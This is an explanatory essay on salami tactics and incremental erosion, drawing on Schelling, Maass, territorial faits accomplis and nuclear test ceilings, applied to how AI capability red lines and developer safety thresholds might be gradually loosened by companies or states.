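# Salami tactics and the incremental erosion of AI capability red lines

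## What are salami tactics, and what counts as an AI red line?

Salami tactics are repeated small advances against someone else's limit, each too minor to provoke the threatened response. The economist Thomas Schelling (1966) illustrated them in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, with a story about a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in, which is not yet being "in" the water. The parent lets this pass, so the child stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. While the parent thinks it over, the child starts wading at the same depth. While the parent wonders whether wading is different, the child goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he keeps walking back and forth. Soon the parent is shouting to him not to swim out of sight.

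Nobody in the story repeals the rule, but "in the water" has no exact meaning, so the child defines it step by step. The parent's pauses help the child, who moves again while the parent is deciding whether the last move broke the rule.

Limits on AI are also vulnerable to salami tactics when they are based on quantities that increase gradually, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, its test scores, or how much it can do without help. Wherever the limit is set, the next step past it can be so small that stopping there seems pedantic.

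The phrase predates Schelling's use of it. In *How we took over Hungary*, Mátyás Rákosi (1952) told trainees of the ruling party how the Communists had displaced the Smallholders' Party, which won 56 per cent of the vote in November 1945 to the Communists' 17. The Communists demanded that the Smallholders expel their own "reactionary" members. In March 1946, after more than 40,000 people had demonstrated in Budapest, the Smallholders expelled 21 deputies. More expulsions followed, then arrests over an alleged conspiracy, and in 1947 the party began to fall apart. "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'", Rákosi said. He described the same method in economic policy, where the Communists asked first for state control of the banks and only later for nationalisation of the largest ones. They gauged likely reactions before each demand and started with modest ones, so that their opponents would have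 no occasion to join forces.

*Time* magazine's *Hungary: Salami Tactics* (1952) gave English readers the wording "thin slice after thin slice", but the salami image was already in use. Popik's *Salami Tactics*, a page on the term's history, reproduces an Oxford English Dictionary citation from June 1947 in which people in Budapest remark that Rákosi has eaten the last of the salami.

Hungary is weak evidence that small steps are enough on their own. Rákosi was boasting to his own side, and he acknowledged the help of Soviet troops, who were in the country throughout. The Communists also claimed the entire security police from the first day, rather than in steps, and refused to share a single post in it. Still, his account gives the attacker's own description of how to decide how much to demand, which is to ask how much the other side will put up with.

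### Commitments, probes and faits accomplis

Schelling applied the idea from party politics to deterrence, where the target of the slicing has made a commitment. A commitment is a promise or threat that its maker has deliberately made hard to abandon, for instance by staking a reputation on it. Backing out then discredits the maker's other commitments too.

Schelling argues that most commitments are nonetheless vague in their details, occasionally by design but more often because nobody can spell out every case. Even a government firmly committed to a border is unlikely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray across it. The commitment therefore does not apply below some level of trespass, and usually neither side knows exactly where that level is.

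A probe is a small trespass that tests whether anyone will object. For example, a state stops a convoy or flies over a border, ready to call the incident an accident if challenged. If nobody objects, it repeats the act on a larger scale, and the trespass becomes a precedent. A qualitative break is a difference of kind that both sides recognise without measuring. Without one, the intruder can keep enlarging the trespass by degrees and never commit the dramatic act that would call for the threatened response.

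Schelling thought salami tactics could fail. In his view, the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time without realising that American tolerance had a limit. He also thought the Korean War may have begun as an incident that those who started it hoped would be too minor to provoke an American response.

Scholars continued to use the phrase loosely for decades. In *Salami Tactics* (2021), the political scientist Richard Maass tried to define it more precisely. He defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation, and he identifies four features.

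- **Rivalry.** The same parties compete over a long period, and each counts the other's gain as its own loss. This is what gives a trivial act its importance, since it may lead to more. Maass leaves out one-off gains such as China's recovery of Hong Kong.
- **Fait accompli.** One side deliberately changes the situation without the other's prior consent. The other must then accept the change or pay to reverse it, and if it chooses to reverse it, it becomes the party that escalates. Maass's examples include Chinese patrols and construction around the Spratly Islands.
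- **Limited scope.** Each slice, or single advance, takes too little to be worth the cost of winning back.
- **Possible repetition.** The aggressor has the prospect of doing it again. It needs no master plan, because an early success can open later chances, and a first slice that fails still belongs to the tactic.

Maass goes on to model when a state should expect these tactics to succeed, but the definition alone shows where the analogy to AI holds and where it is weaker. A training run fits the idea of a fait accompli reasonably well, because once the developer finishes it, the model exists, and a government or rival that objects must live with the model or act against it. Limited scope also fits whenever each model is only somewhat more capable than the last. Rivalry fits less well, since some of the most important AI limits have no rival on the other side.

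### Red lines and the terms for measuring them

A red line is a stated limit that, if crossed, should bring a response such as a halt, a penalty or an attack. Definitions of AI red lines vary. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and since signed by more than 300 prominent people, limits the term to prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. One use it would forbid is giving an AI system nuclear launch authority. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also includes capabilities, so a red line can forbid a system from being able to do something, whether or not anyone has done it yet. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasises the response, treating red lines as thresholds that trigger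 large reactions from developers or governments. The researchers interviewed disagreed about whether such lines would work, and even supporters saw difficulties in implementing them.

Red lines are hardest to define for capabilities. Whether a government has given a machine authority to launch missiles is a yes-or-no question, but a model's ability to help a novice with a dangerous experiment is a matter of degree, and the next model may be slightly better at it.

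The Global Call asked governments to agree on international lines by the end of 2026, but in November they were not close. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, without the United States or China. The developers that signed promise mechanisms for shutting their models down, but the text names no capability at which anyone must use them. Later that month, President Trump rejected global regulation while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then asked countries to agree on a shared framework within another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

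The existing red lines depend on a few technical terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines most of them in its glossary. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations are ten times as many as 10^25. Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most compute. During this stage, a model learns patterns from a very large body of data, which for a language model mostly means learning to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text at the end of pretraining, and perplexity expresses the same measure on another scale. Lower values are better on both.

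Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. Developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't, for example by checking whether code runs or a proof is correct. Abilities that a model gains this way therefore don't show up in its pretraining loss.

A benchmark is a standard test, often with a numerical score, for comparing systems on the same tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". Any flaw in a benchmark is therefore also a flaw in a red line defined by a score on it.

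A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. It is the "if" half of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model gains a named ability, named safeguards will be in place or work will stop. In an example from *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024), if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

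### Who draws the line, and against whom

States may draw red lines against other states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence in which each power stands ready to sabotage a rival's destabilising AI project, ideally by cyberattack rather than by bombing data centres. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the red lines in such an arrangement must be clear, open to monitoring, well communicated, and tied to the action that the deterring state wants to prevent. Its example is training a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber ability. Red lines between states are the closest to Schelling's and Maass's cases, and this example has the same weakness as the parent's rule, because "advanced" is a matter of degree.

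Governments also draw lines for companies, and have tended to use training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report on models above 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both are red lines only in a mild sense, since crossing them brings duties and paperwork but does not by itself stop anything. The rivalry is also milder, because a company that would rather not file a report has no general interest in weakening the state. It could still argue, model after model, that the newest one differs too little from the last to need fresh scrutiny.

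In the remaining case, a company sets a red line for itself. By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a detailed framework of if-then commitments, and Karnofsky observed that their thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation. For biological risk, Google's early wording was "significantly enabling" a non-expert, and OpenAI's was "meaningfully improved assistance". Neither phrase specifies how much help counts, and the company that wrote the threshold also chooses the test and interprets the result.

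"Red lines" is also currently used for limits that a supplier sets on what a government may do with a model, which reverses the second relation. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company shared Anthropic's red lines in a dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) quotes him as wanting to exclude domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. These limits do not restrict how capable the model may become.

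### Slicing and drift

Maass's definition covers only deliberate acts. A limit can also weaken through small changes that nobody intended as an attack on it, which is called drift. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on military AI, allows for both, arguing that shifting risk thresholds weaken long-established principles of safety engineering "purposely or inadvertently". A participant in the online discussion of *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line* (2026), a forum post about AI limits, illustrates drift with an old joke. The managers of a shrinking reservoir have a sign that forbids drinking below a certain level. Whenever the water drops to that level, they move the sign down five feet and call it "restructuring the baseline".

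Deliberate slicing and drift can leave identical traces, but the difference affects what can be done about them. A slicer watches the defender and adjusts, so a threat or a reputation for overreacting may have some effect. When a company loosens its own threshold, there may be nobody to deter. Its staff may have a sound reason each time, perhaps that the old test has become too easy or that the original definition was muddled. Karnofsky defended early, rough frameworks on the ground that companies would refine them as they learned, which is a reasonable way to begin when nobody yet knows where the thresholds belong. But when a company makes any single revision, an honest correction and a step of drift may look exactly alike. Seeing how far the line has moved requires comparing the present line with the first one.

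Anyone who treats every revision as an attack will punish companies for admitting that a test was bad. But treating every revision as drift means accepting the excuse that Schelling's prober has ready, that the trespass was an accident.

A company with a safety pledge is both the enforcer of the rule and the party bound by it. Even without an opponent trying to erode the rule, revisions can consistently loosen it. If commercial pressure favours the looser reading every time the question comes up, a series of changes made in good faith can weaken the rule as much as a deliberate campaign would have.

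## Why is each small step so hard to punish?

A defender may notice every small step and still have a good reason to leave each one unpunished. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explained why by looking at how commitments work in practice. Maass later put the defender's reasoning into a formal model, which also helps identify when a small step is worth punishing.

### From probe to precedent

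Schelling begins by observing that most commitments are vague, sometimes deliberately. In the 1950s President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island off the Chinese coast. The response would depend on whether they judged the attack to be a prelude to one on Formosa (Taiwan). Enforcing a vague commitment is also burdensome. Schelling notes that even people who guard their legal rights jealously will overlook a minor trespass because going to court costs too much.

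The same vagueness affects an AI red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An engineer who checks each change before approving it has surely given meaningful approval, but it is harder to say whether one who approves a month of changes in advance has done so.

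A vague commitment invites a probe, because the intruder can call it an accident. That excuse takes away the defender's reason to retaliate and lets the intruder withdraw without seeming to back down, so the intruder loses little if the probe fails. Schelling's example is the "volunteers" whom Communist governments sent into foreign conflicts. Their presence did not quite trigger the other side's commitment, but it made that commitment look weak.

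An intruder whose first small step goes unanswered gains some claim to continue. A border guard who let ten trucks through last month now has to explain why eleven are intolerable. The political scientist Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives his students a hypothetical example. The Soviet Union sends military advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades to help with the training. After some incidents on the edge of West Berlin, which it blames on the West, it sends a division to keep things calm. It then cuts the road to the city, and the East Germans offer to supply its residents. At each step the Americans ask whether this is an invasion, and each time there is an argument that it is not. The division would have been very alarming at the start, but it looks less so because tanks are already there.

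The threatened response is also too large for any one of these steps. A threat of general war may deter an invasion of Western Europe, but hardly anyone would start such a war over a few advisers.

Once the intruder has taken a step, the defender also has a harder task. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which keeps an adversary from starting something, from "compellence", which makes an adversary do something, such as leave. A driver who parks across a road deters other drivers passively, because any collision would be their decision. A driver who wants the parked car moved has to threaten to ram it, and the threat has to be believable even though the driver can still brake. The defender starts out as the parked driver, but after a slice the intruder is the one parked and the defender has to make the threat.

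### The defender's calculation

The model in Maass's *Salami Tactics* has two stages. First, one state decides whether to carry out a fait accompli. If it does, its rival decides whether to accept the result or retaliate, by force or by other means such as economic sanctions. The rival's choice depends on four quantities:

- i, the influence it loses from this slice
- x_R, the further losses it expects if it lets the slice pass
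- r, the cost of retaliating
- v, the probability that retaliation reverses the slice

A rival that accepts the slice loses i + x_R. A rival that retaliates pays r and still has a 1 − v chance of losing i + x_R. It should therefore accept when

r > v(i + x_R)

or, in words, when retaliation costs more than the present and future influence it would save on average.

The slicer pays a cost c to carry out the step. It gains i, along with later gains that it values at x_S. If it is sure that its rival will accept, it needs only i + x_S to be greater than c. Maass combines the two requirements:

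r > v(c + x_R − x_S)

Each letter corresponds to one of his five conditions. Salami tactics are most attractive when retaliation would hurt the defender a lot (high r) and be unlikely to reverse the step (low v), when the slicer gives up little to take the step (low c), when the defender has little fear of further steps (low x_R), and when the slicer expects further gains (high x_S).

The combined formula doesn't include the size of the slice, i, because the slicer can choose it. The formula shows whether some size would be both worth taking and too small to punish. A slice can't be smaller than zero, so if the defender's fear of later losses is greater than r divided by v, even the tiniest slice is worth punishing.

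Maass illustrates the five conditions with the American annexation of Florida. In the 1810s Spain's empire was falling apart, and a war with the United States might have finished it. In 1810 President Madison sent a single agent to encourage an uprising in West Florida, and after rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge he annexed the district. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson took every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine, which left Spain with little hope of recovering the territory. American leaders blamed rebels, pirates and Jackson himself, and offered Spain a firm boundary further west. The two countries signed a treaty to that effect in 1819. Six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated it, asked Mexico to move the boundary. Maass chose this case because it fitted the model closely, so it does little to test the conditions.

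A slicer that expects retaliation still gains by going ahead if (1 − v)(i + x_S) is greater than c + u, where u is the punishment it suffers. Maass reads Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 as such a case. President Putin probably expected sanctions, though perhaps milder ones than those that followed. Russia's prime minister later estimated that the sanctions had cost more than $100 billion by the end of 2015. But nothing short of war was likely to reverse the annexation. When v is close to zero, punishment deters the slicer only if it outweighs everything the slicer hopes to gain.

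### Ten slices

In an invented example, a defender could lose ten slices worth 2 units each. The defender loses 5 units by retaliating, and retaliation succeeds with probability 0.8. If it succeeds, the defender recovers the current slice and keeps all the later ones, but doesn't recover the earlier ones.

A single slice is never worth punishing on its own, because retaliation saves 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average but loses 5. Ten slices together are worth 20, so stopping the whole series at the start would save 16 on average for the same loss of 5.

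At each slice, then, the defender has to judge the chance, q, that the rest will follow. At the first slice the later ones are worth 18, so the defender gains from retaliating only if 0.8 × (2 + 18q) is greater than 5, which requires q to be at least about 24 per cent. This threshold rises as fewer slices remain.

| Slice | Value of the later slices | Chance of the rest following that would justify retaliation |
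|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 | about 24% |
| 3rd | 14 | about 30% |
| 5th | 10 | about 43% |
| 7th | 6 | about 71% |
| 8th | 4 | retaliation never pays |

From the eighth slice on, even certainty does not make punishment worthwhile. The last three slices are worth 6 together, so an 80 per cent chance of saving them is worth 4.8, less than the cost of 5.

Each slice gives the defender more evidence of a campaign but leaves less to save by stopping it. One slice is little evidence, and by the seventh, when the pattern is obvious, most of the loss is past recovery. Suppose that all ten slices really are coming. A defender who retaliates at the first slice can expect to lose 9 in total: 5 from retaliating, plus a one-in-five chance of losing all 20 anyway. A defender who waits until the seventh has already lost 12 and can expect to lose another 6.6, for a total of 18.6, which is barely better than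 the 20 lost by doing nothing.

The defender may also have good reason to wait. The percentages in the table compare retaliating now with never retaliating, but the defender could accept the first slice and retaliate only if a second one came. If a second slice would prove that all the rest were coming, waiting would be the better plan unless the defender already put the chance of a full campaign above 68 per cent. In practice a second slice seldom proves this, and the defender can then make the same argument for waiting until the third. The parent in Schelling's story, who keeps pausing to think, is therefore not being foolish at any particular moment.

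### Why the slicer says that each step is the last

In Maass's model, the slicer's expected gains and the defender's expected losses are separate quantities, and the slicer benefits when the first is high and the second is low. A slicer that plans to take all ten slices therefore has a strong incentive to describe each one as the last.

The slicer also does not need to convince the defender that each slice is the last. In the example, the defender should let the first slice pass if they think the chance of more is below 24 per cent. By the seventh slice, they should let it pass even if they are 70 per cent sure that more is coming.

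Maass adds that such assurances give arguments to people on the defender's side who already favour restraint. During the seizure of Crimea, Putin suggested that the soldiers in unmarked uniforms were local "self-defence groups" who might have bought their clothes in shops. He admitted only later that Russian servicemen had backed them. A promise to stop is poor evidence by itself, because a state can make it whether or not it means to stop. Such promises also become less convincing with use, because frequent and brazen steps make the defender suspect that the slicer's aims have no limit.

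### How states have gained territory

If small unilateral steps are so hard to punish, we would expect states to take them often. The best evidence comes from Dan Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), which counted cases in which states gained territory from one another between 1918 and 2016. It found 112 land grabs by fait accompli, but only 13 publicly declared threats that made another state give up territory.

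In the lecture slides *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) explains his categories with a robber who wants a man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man won't fight to get it back, which is a fait accompli. Among states, Altman classes an attempt to conquer a whole country as brute force and an attempt to take a small part of one as a land grab.

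He also counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands, led to a war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36, which is discouraging for countries that rely on an ally's promise to defend them.

The nine-to-one ratio compares gains and does not measure how often each method works when a state tries it. States may issue few ultimatums over territory, in which case few could succeed. Altman's 13 cases also include only public threats, so the count would miss a government that gave up land after a private warning. Most importantly for this subject, a land grab need not belong to a series. A state that takes one island and stops has carried out a fait accompli, but it has used salami tactics in Maass's sense only if it had the prospect of taking more. The data are therefore stronger evidence for one part of Schelling's account,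 that defenders often let a limited seizure stand, than for the idea of a patient campaign.

Later work makes the patient campaign look less typical. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that since 1945 states have more often seized territory to be seen seizing it, and that the motive often lies in the career incentives of military officers. Maass's model, by contrast, assumes a calculating state. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, Altman has extended his data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and finds that miscalculated faits accomplis have sparked many of the wars since 1945.

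### When slicing fails

The slicer can miscalculate because every quantity in Maass's model is its own estimate, including how much the defender fears the next step. Schelling gave Cuba as an example of such a mistake, though he allowed that Soviet leaders might have hoped American tolerance would grow with practice.

In September 1962 the Soviet government warned that an attack on Cuba would start a war. On 22 October President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had been secretly placing nuclear missiles there, demanded their removal and ordered a naval quarantine of the island. Slantchev stresses that the quarantine left the next move to Moscow, whose ships had to turn back or risk war by sailing through. This put the United States back in the position of the parked car. The Soviet government accused the Americans of piracy but did not treat the quarantine as an act of war, and it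 later withdrew the missiles.

The Soviet Union may have failed in Cuba because it stopped slicing. Schelling reads the crisis as a gradual build-up in which one more addition was finally too much, but installing nuclear missiles was a large step, different in kind from sending advisers or ordinary weapons. The Suez Canal is a similarly doubtful example of slicing that failed. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, cites Egypt's nationalisation of the canal in 1956, which led to an Israeli invasion that President Nasser probably did not intend to provoke. Jackson classes it as a fait accompli but not a gradual one, so it is better evidence of the risk of sudden grabs than of small ones.

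In a clearer case, from June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied policy. The French called their planned annexation a "minor frontier adjustment" and said they would treat any effort to remove them as a hostile act. Expelling an ally by force would have been very disruptive. President Truman instead told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The army depended entirely on those supplies, so the threat worked. In Maass's terms, Truman had found a form of retaliation that had few drawbacks for the United States and was very likely to succeed.

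Schelling also proposed that defenders who cannot define their commitments precisely could compensate by acquiring a reputation for sometimes reacting when they don't need to. If a defender cannot set a reliable tripwire everywhere, he wrote, an occasional booby trap placed at random may serve somewhat the same purpose.

Extending the ten-slice example shows how this might work. Suppose that each slice is also worth 2 to the slicer, who loses nothing by taking it unless the defender retaliates, and then loses 10. If the slicer knows that the defender retaliates at random 18 per cent of the time, the tenth slice is no longer worth taking, because it brings in about 1.7 on average and carries an expected punishment of 1.8. The ninth slice then can't lead to a profitable tenth, so it isn't worth taking either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier slice. A fairly small chance of an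 unreasonable response can therefore deter the whole series.

A threat to punish every small step is hard to make believable. The defender loses 5 each time it retaliates to save a slice worth 2, so a sensible defender will be tempted not to retaliate. Schelling doubted that a defender could rely on seeming irrational. He thought a government that had to seem responsible could not go on seeming impulsive forever, and that the Soviet Union would expect Americans to find a way to give it "one more chance".

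In his Cuba address, Kennedy promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if a single nuclear missile left Cuba for any country in the hemisphere. Schelling found this threat "not entirely incredible", even though it conflicted with Kennedy's own policy of keeping responses in proportion. No government can guarantee that it will stay moderate in a crisis, so anyone using salami tactics always runs some risk of a disproportionate response. Relying on unpredictable punishment is a poor fit for ordinary regulation, because courts generally expect an agency to treat similar cases alike, and so it could hardly halt one training run in six at random.

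### Which conditions does AI development meet?

The risk or expense of retaliating is the most plausible of the five. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project risks starting a wider conflict, and a company that enforces its own red line gives up the revenue from the model it holds back. *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis of proposals to deter rival AI projects, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Two require the deterring state's capability and will to be credible, and another requires that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. Salami tactics undermine this last requirement, because a rival may get most of the way to a dangerous system through steps that each stay on the permitted side of the line.

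Whether a step in AI can be reversed depends on who holds the model. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can reliably recall one after strangers have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A government also cannot make researchers forget a training method.

Leading models are expensive to train, but crossing a red line may add little to that expense for a developer that wants the better model for commercial reasons anyway. Secrecy can make crossing it easier still, because a slicer needs no excuse for a step that nobody has noticed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than supporters of AI deterrence admit.

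AI fits the condition that one gain leads to further gains very well. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, outlines the argument that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates AI research, because better systems would help build even better ones. A modest step could then be worth much more than it appears.

That same prospect makes the remaining condition, that the defender has little fear of future steps, the most doubtful. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it might invent weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, so its rivals have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage. Governments that believe this should be willing to punish even an early step. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* assumes instead that the transition will consist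 of many steps that accumulate over a long period, some conferring more power than others. A government that agrees has less reason to treat any one step as decisive, and may convince itself to wait.

It is also hard for AI developers to claim that each step is the last, since they openly plan to build more capable models. By the arithmetic of the ten slices, a defender who is certain that more steps are coming should act early. Many governments have not, and one likely reason is that, unlike a rival in Maass's model, they do not regard the later steps as losses. A more capable model may bring a government tax revenue, better medicine or an advantage over a foreign rival, so the regulator's expected losses may be close to zero however many models are coming. The developer then has to persuade the regulator that the next model will also be safe, without needing to promise that it will stop.

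## What makes a line hold against small steps?

A defender who cannot realistically punish every small step needs a line that nobody can cross gradually. Schelling thought such lines exist and that the best ones mark a difference in kind, such as between none and some. His argument starts from the question of how people agree when they cannot communicate.

### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) put several such puzzles to informal samples of people. In one, two players each claim a share of $100, and they get what they claim only if the claims total no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another, the players command opposing armies on a map with a river, and each must choose a line for their troops to hold. If the lines overlap or leave a gap, the armies clash. Twenty-eight people drew their line along the river. The 15 who didn't drew 14 different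 lines, so almost any pairing of them would have ended in a clash.

The river and the even split are focal points, outcomes that people settle on without agreement because each expects the others to see them as obvious. A focal point can be unfair (the river may leave one commander with much worse land), but it has to stand out, preferably alone. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who headed for a crossroads each picked a different one.

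Schelling argued that focal points also influence people who can talk to each other. In most bargaining, both sides would accept a range of outcomes rather than have no deal, so neither can easily prove that it won't retreat a little further. Each tries to guess what the other will insist on, knowing that the other is guessing too. They settle where stopping needs no explanation, even though the only argument for stopping there may be "If not here, where?" A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but one who comes down to 49 looks as if he will keep conceding.

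Once the child in Schelling's story is wading, the parent has no reason to draw the line at one depth rather than an inch deeper. A rule against wet feet would have given the parent a clear place to draw it.

In war, enemies often have to settle on limits with little or no negotiation. The European powers did not use gas against one another's armies in the Second World War. They could have imagined many partial limits, such as gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, but "no gas" avoided the further questions these would have raised about how much gas to allow and where. In Korea, the fighting stayed south of the Yalu River, the border with China, and neither side used nuclear weapons. Schelling concluded that limits reached this way must differ in quality from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree".

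In Schelling's puzzles, however, both players lose if they fail to coordinate, whereas a slicer might prefer no limit at all. Schelling recognised this problem, noting that a state may refuse to discuss limits on war to make its enemy more afraid to start one. A focal point can therefore restrain a slicer only if the slicer also fears the clash.

### All or nothing

Schelling developed the point in *Arms and Influence*, in passages reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). If an army allows itself ten nuclear weapons, he asks, why not eleven, or a hundred? If it may use them only on troops, how close can the troops be to a village? If it may destroy one important bridge, a second target will soon look almost as important. A rule of "no nuclears" avoids these problems. Schelling observed that everybody knows the difference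 between nuclear and ordinary explosives, even though a small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than an equal force of ordinary explosive dropped in a single raid.

In an appendix to the 1960 book, Schelling had suggested a way to test the idea. Several people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons, which may specify sizes, targets, users or anything else, and they win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who chose a simple limit would find partners and that people who chose an elaborate one would find few or none. He did not claim that the test would prove which limits survive a war.

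A difference in kind makes a crossing easier to spot, but Schelling thought the implications of a crossing mattered more. When an army crosses a border with no obvious stopping place further in, a government that tolerates the crossing seems to concede everything behind it. *The Art of Commitment* illustrates this with California. If the United States let the Soviet Union take California, it could hardly persuade Soviet leaders that it would fight for Texas. It might announce that it would defend a line at the Mississippi, which Schelling considered slightly less implausible than other lines in that part of the country. But the Soviets would have good reason to doubt the announcement after watching the Americans give up a state.

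A commitment weakens when it comes in degrees. Schelling thought a homeland deters attack well because people treat it as all or nothing. The Soviet bloc had some of this quality while it was nearly a single stretch of territory. Cuba was far away and hard for Moscow to control by force, so including it made membership of the bloc a matter of degree, and Schelling expected the resulting doubt to spread to countries on the Soviet border.

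He also noticed that geography gave the United States an advantage. A war in Iran or central Europe could spill into Soviet territory a few miles at a time, through hot pursuit or the bombing of supply lines, but it could not spread gradually into Massachusetts because an enemy would have to cross an ocean first.

### 150 kilotons and zero

Governments have tried both kinds of limit on nuclear testing. In July 1974 President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Nothing distinctive happens at 150 kilotons. Because designers cannot predict the force of an explosion exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, but both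 governments said they would respect the ceiling in the meantime.

Each side had to estimate the size of the other's tests from distant seismic recordings. American officials put the uncertainty at about a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton explosion might look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. If the Soviet Union had tested exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, and the estimates had been too high as often as too low, about half of its tests would have looked like violations.

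In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Many seismologists disagreed. The hot rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's signal than the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so judging Soviet tests by the Nevada scale would overestimate their size. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the ceiling. The two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites that year, and in June 1990 they agreed on rules for on-site measurement of larger tests.

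The 150-kiloton ceiling probably held, which is evidence against the view that a line must mark a difference of kind to hold. Neither country had much to gain from exceeding it slightly, by testing at 160 kilotons for example. But for most of those sixteen years, neither could prove to the other that it was complying.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size. The nuclear powers had first wanted an exemption for very small explosions but disagreed on the size limit. France and then the United States backed a limit of zero in August 1995, which is roughly what Schelling's prize exercise would lead us to expect.

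With the limit on nuclear test explosions set at zero, inspectors no longer have to argue about how large an explosion was, but they may still have to argue about whether one happened. In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero standard, which Russia denied. A small enough explosion can escape the monitoring network. Governments also still carry out "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and outside observers have difficulty distinguishing these from a tiny forbidden test.

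The treaty has never entered into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Even so, only North Korea openly exploded a nuclear device between 1999 and 2025, whereas the nuclear powers had conducted dozens of tests a year during much of the Cold War. The zero line does not fully explain this decline, because the Cold War had ended and computer simulation had reduced the need for tests.

### Iran's uranium

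Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and bomb designers generally want about 90. Enrichment raises the percentage gradually, and the same machines can be used at every level. A government that wants to stop a rival's nuclear programme could draw its line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. The political scientists Altman and Miller study how a state seeking nuclear weapons can exploit weaknesses in each of these lines.

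In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, which set the line at zero. Iran kept enriching. In the 2015 nuclear deal, the United States and five other powers accepted enrichment up to 3.67 per cent, with a stockpile too small for one bomb. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. From May 2019 Iran abandoned its own obligations in stages. It announced a new step about every sixty days and described the steps as reversible.

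| Date | Highest enrichment level | Share of the work needed to reach 90% | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (limit in the deal) | 3.67% | 59% | |
| July 2019 | 4.5% | 65% | Protests. In January 2020 the European parties opened the deal's dispute procedure but did not restore UN sanctions |
| January 2021 | 20% | 89% | European condemnation, then talks in Vienna from April |
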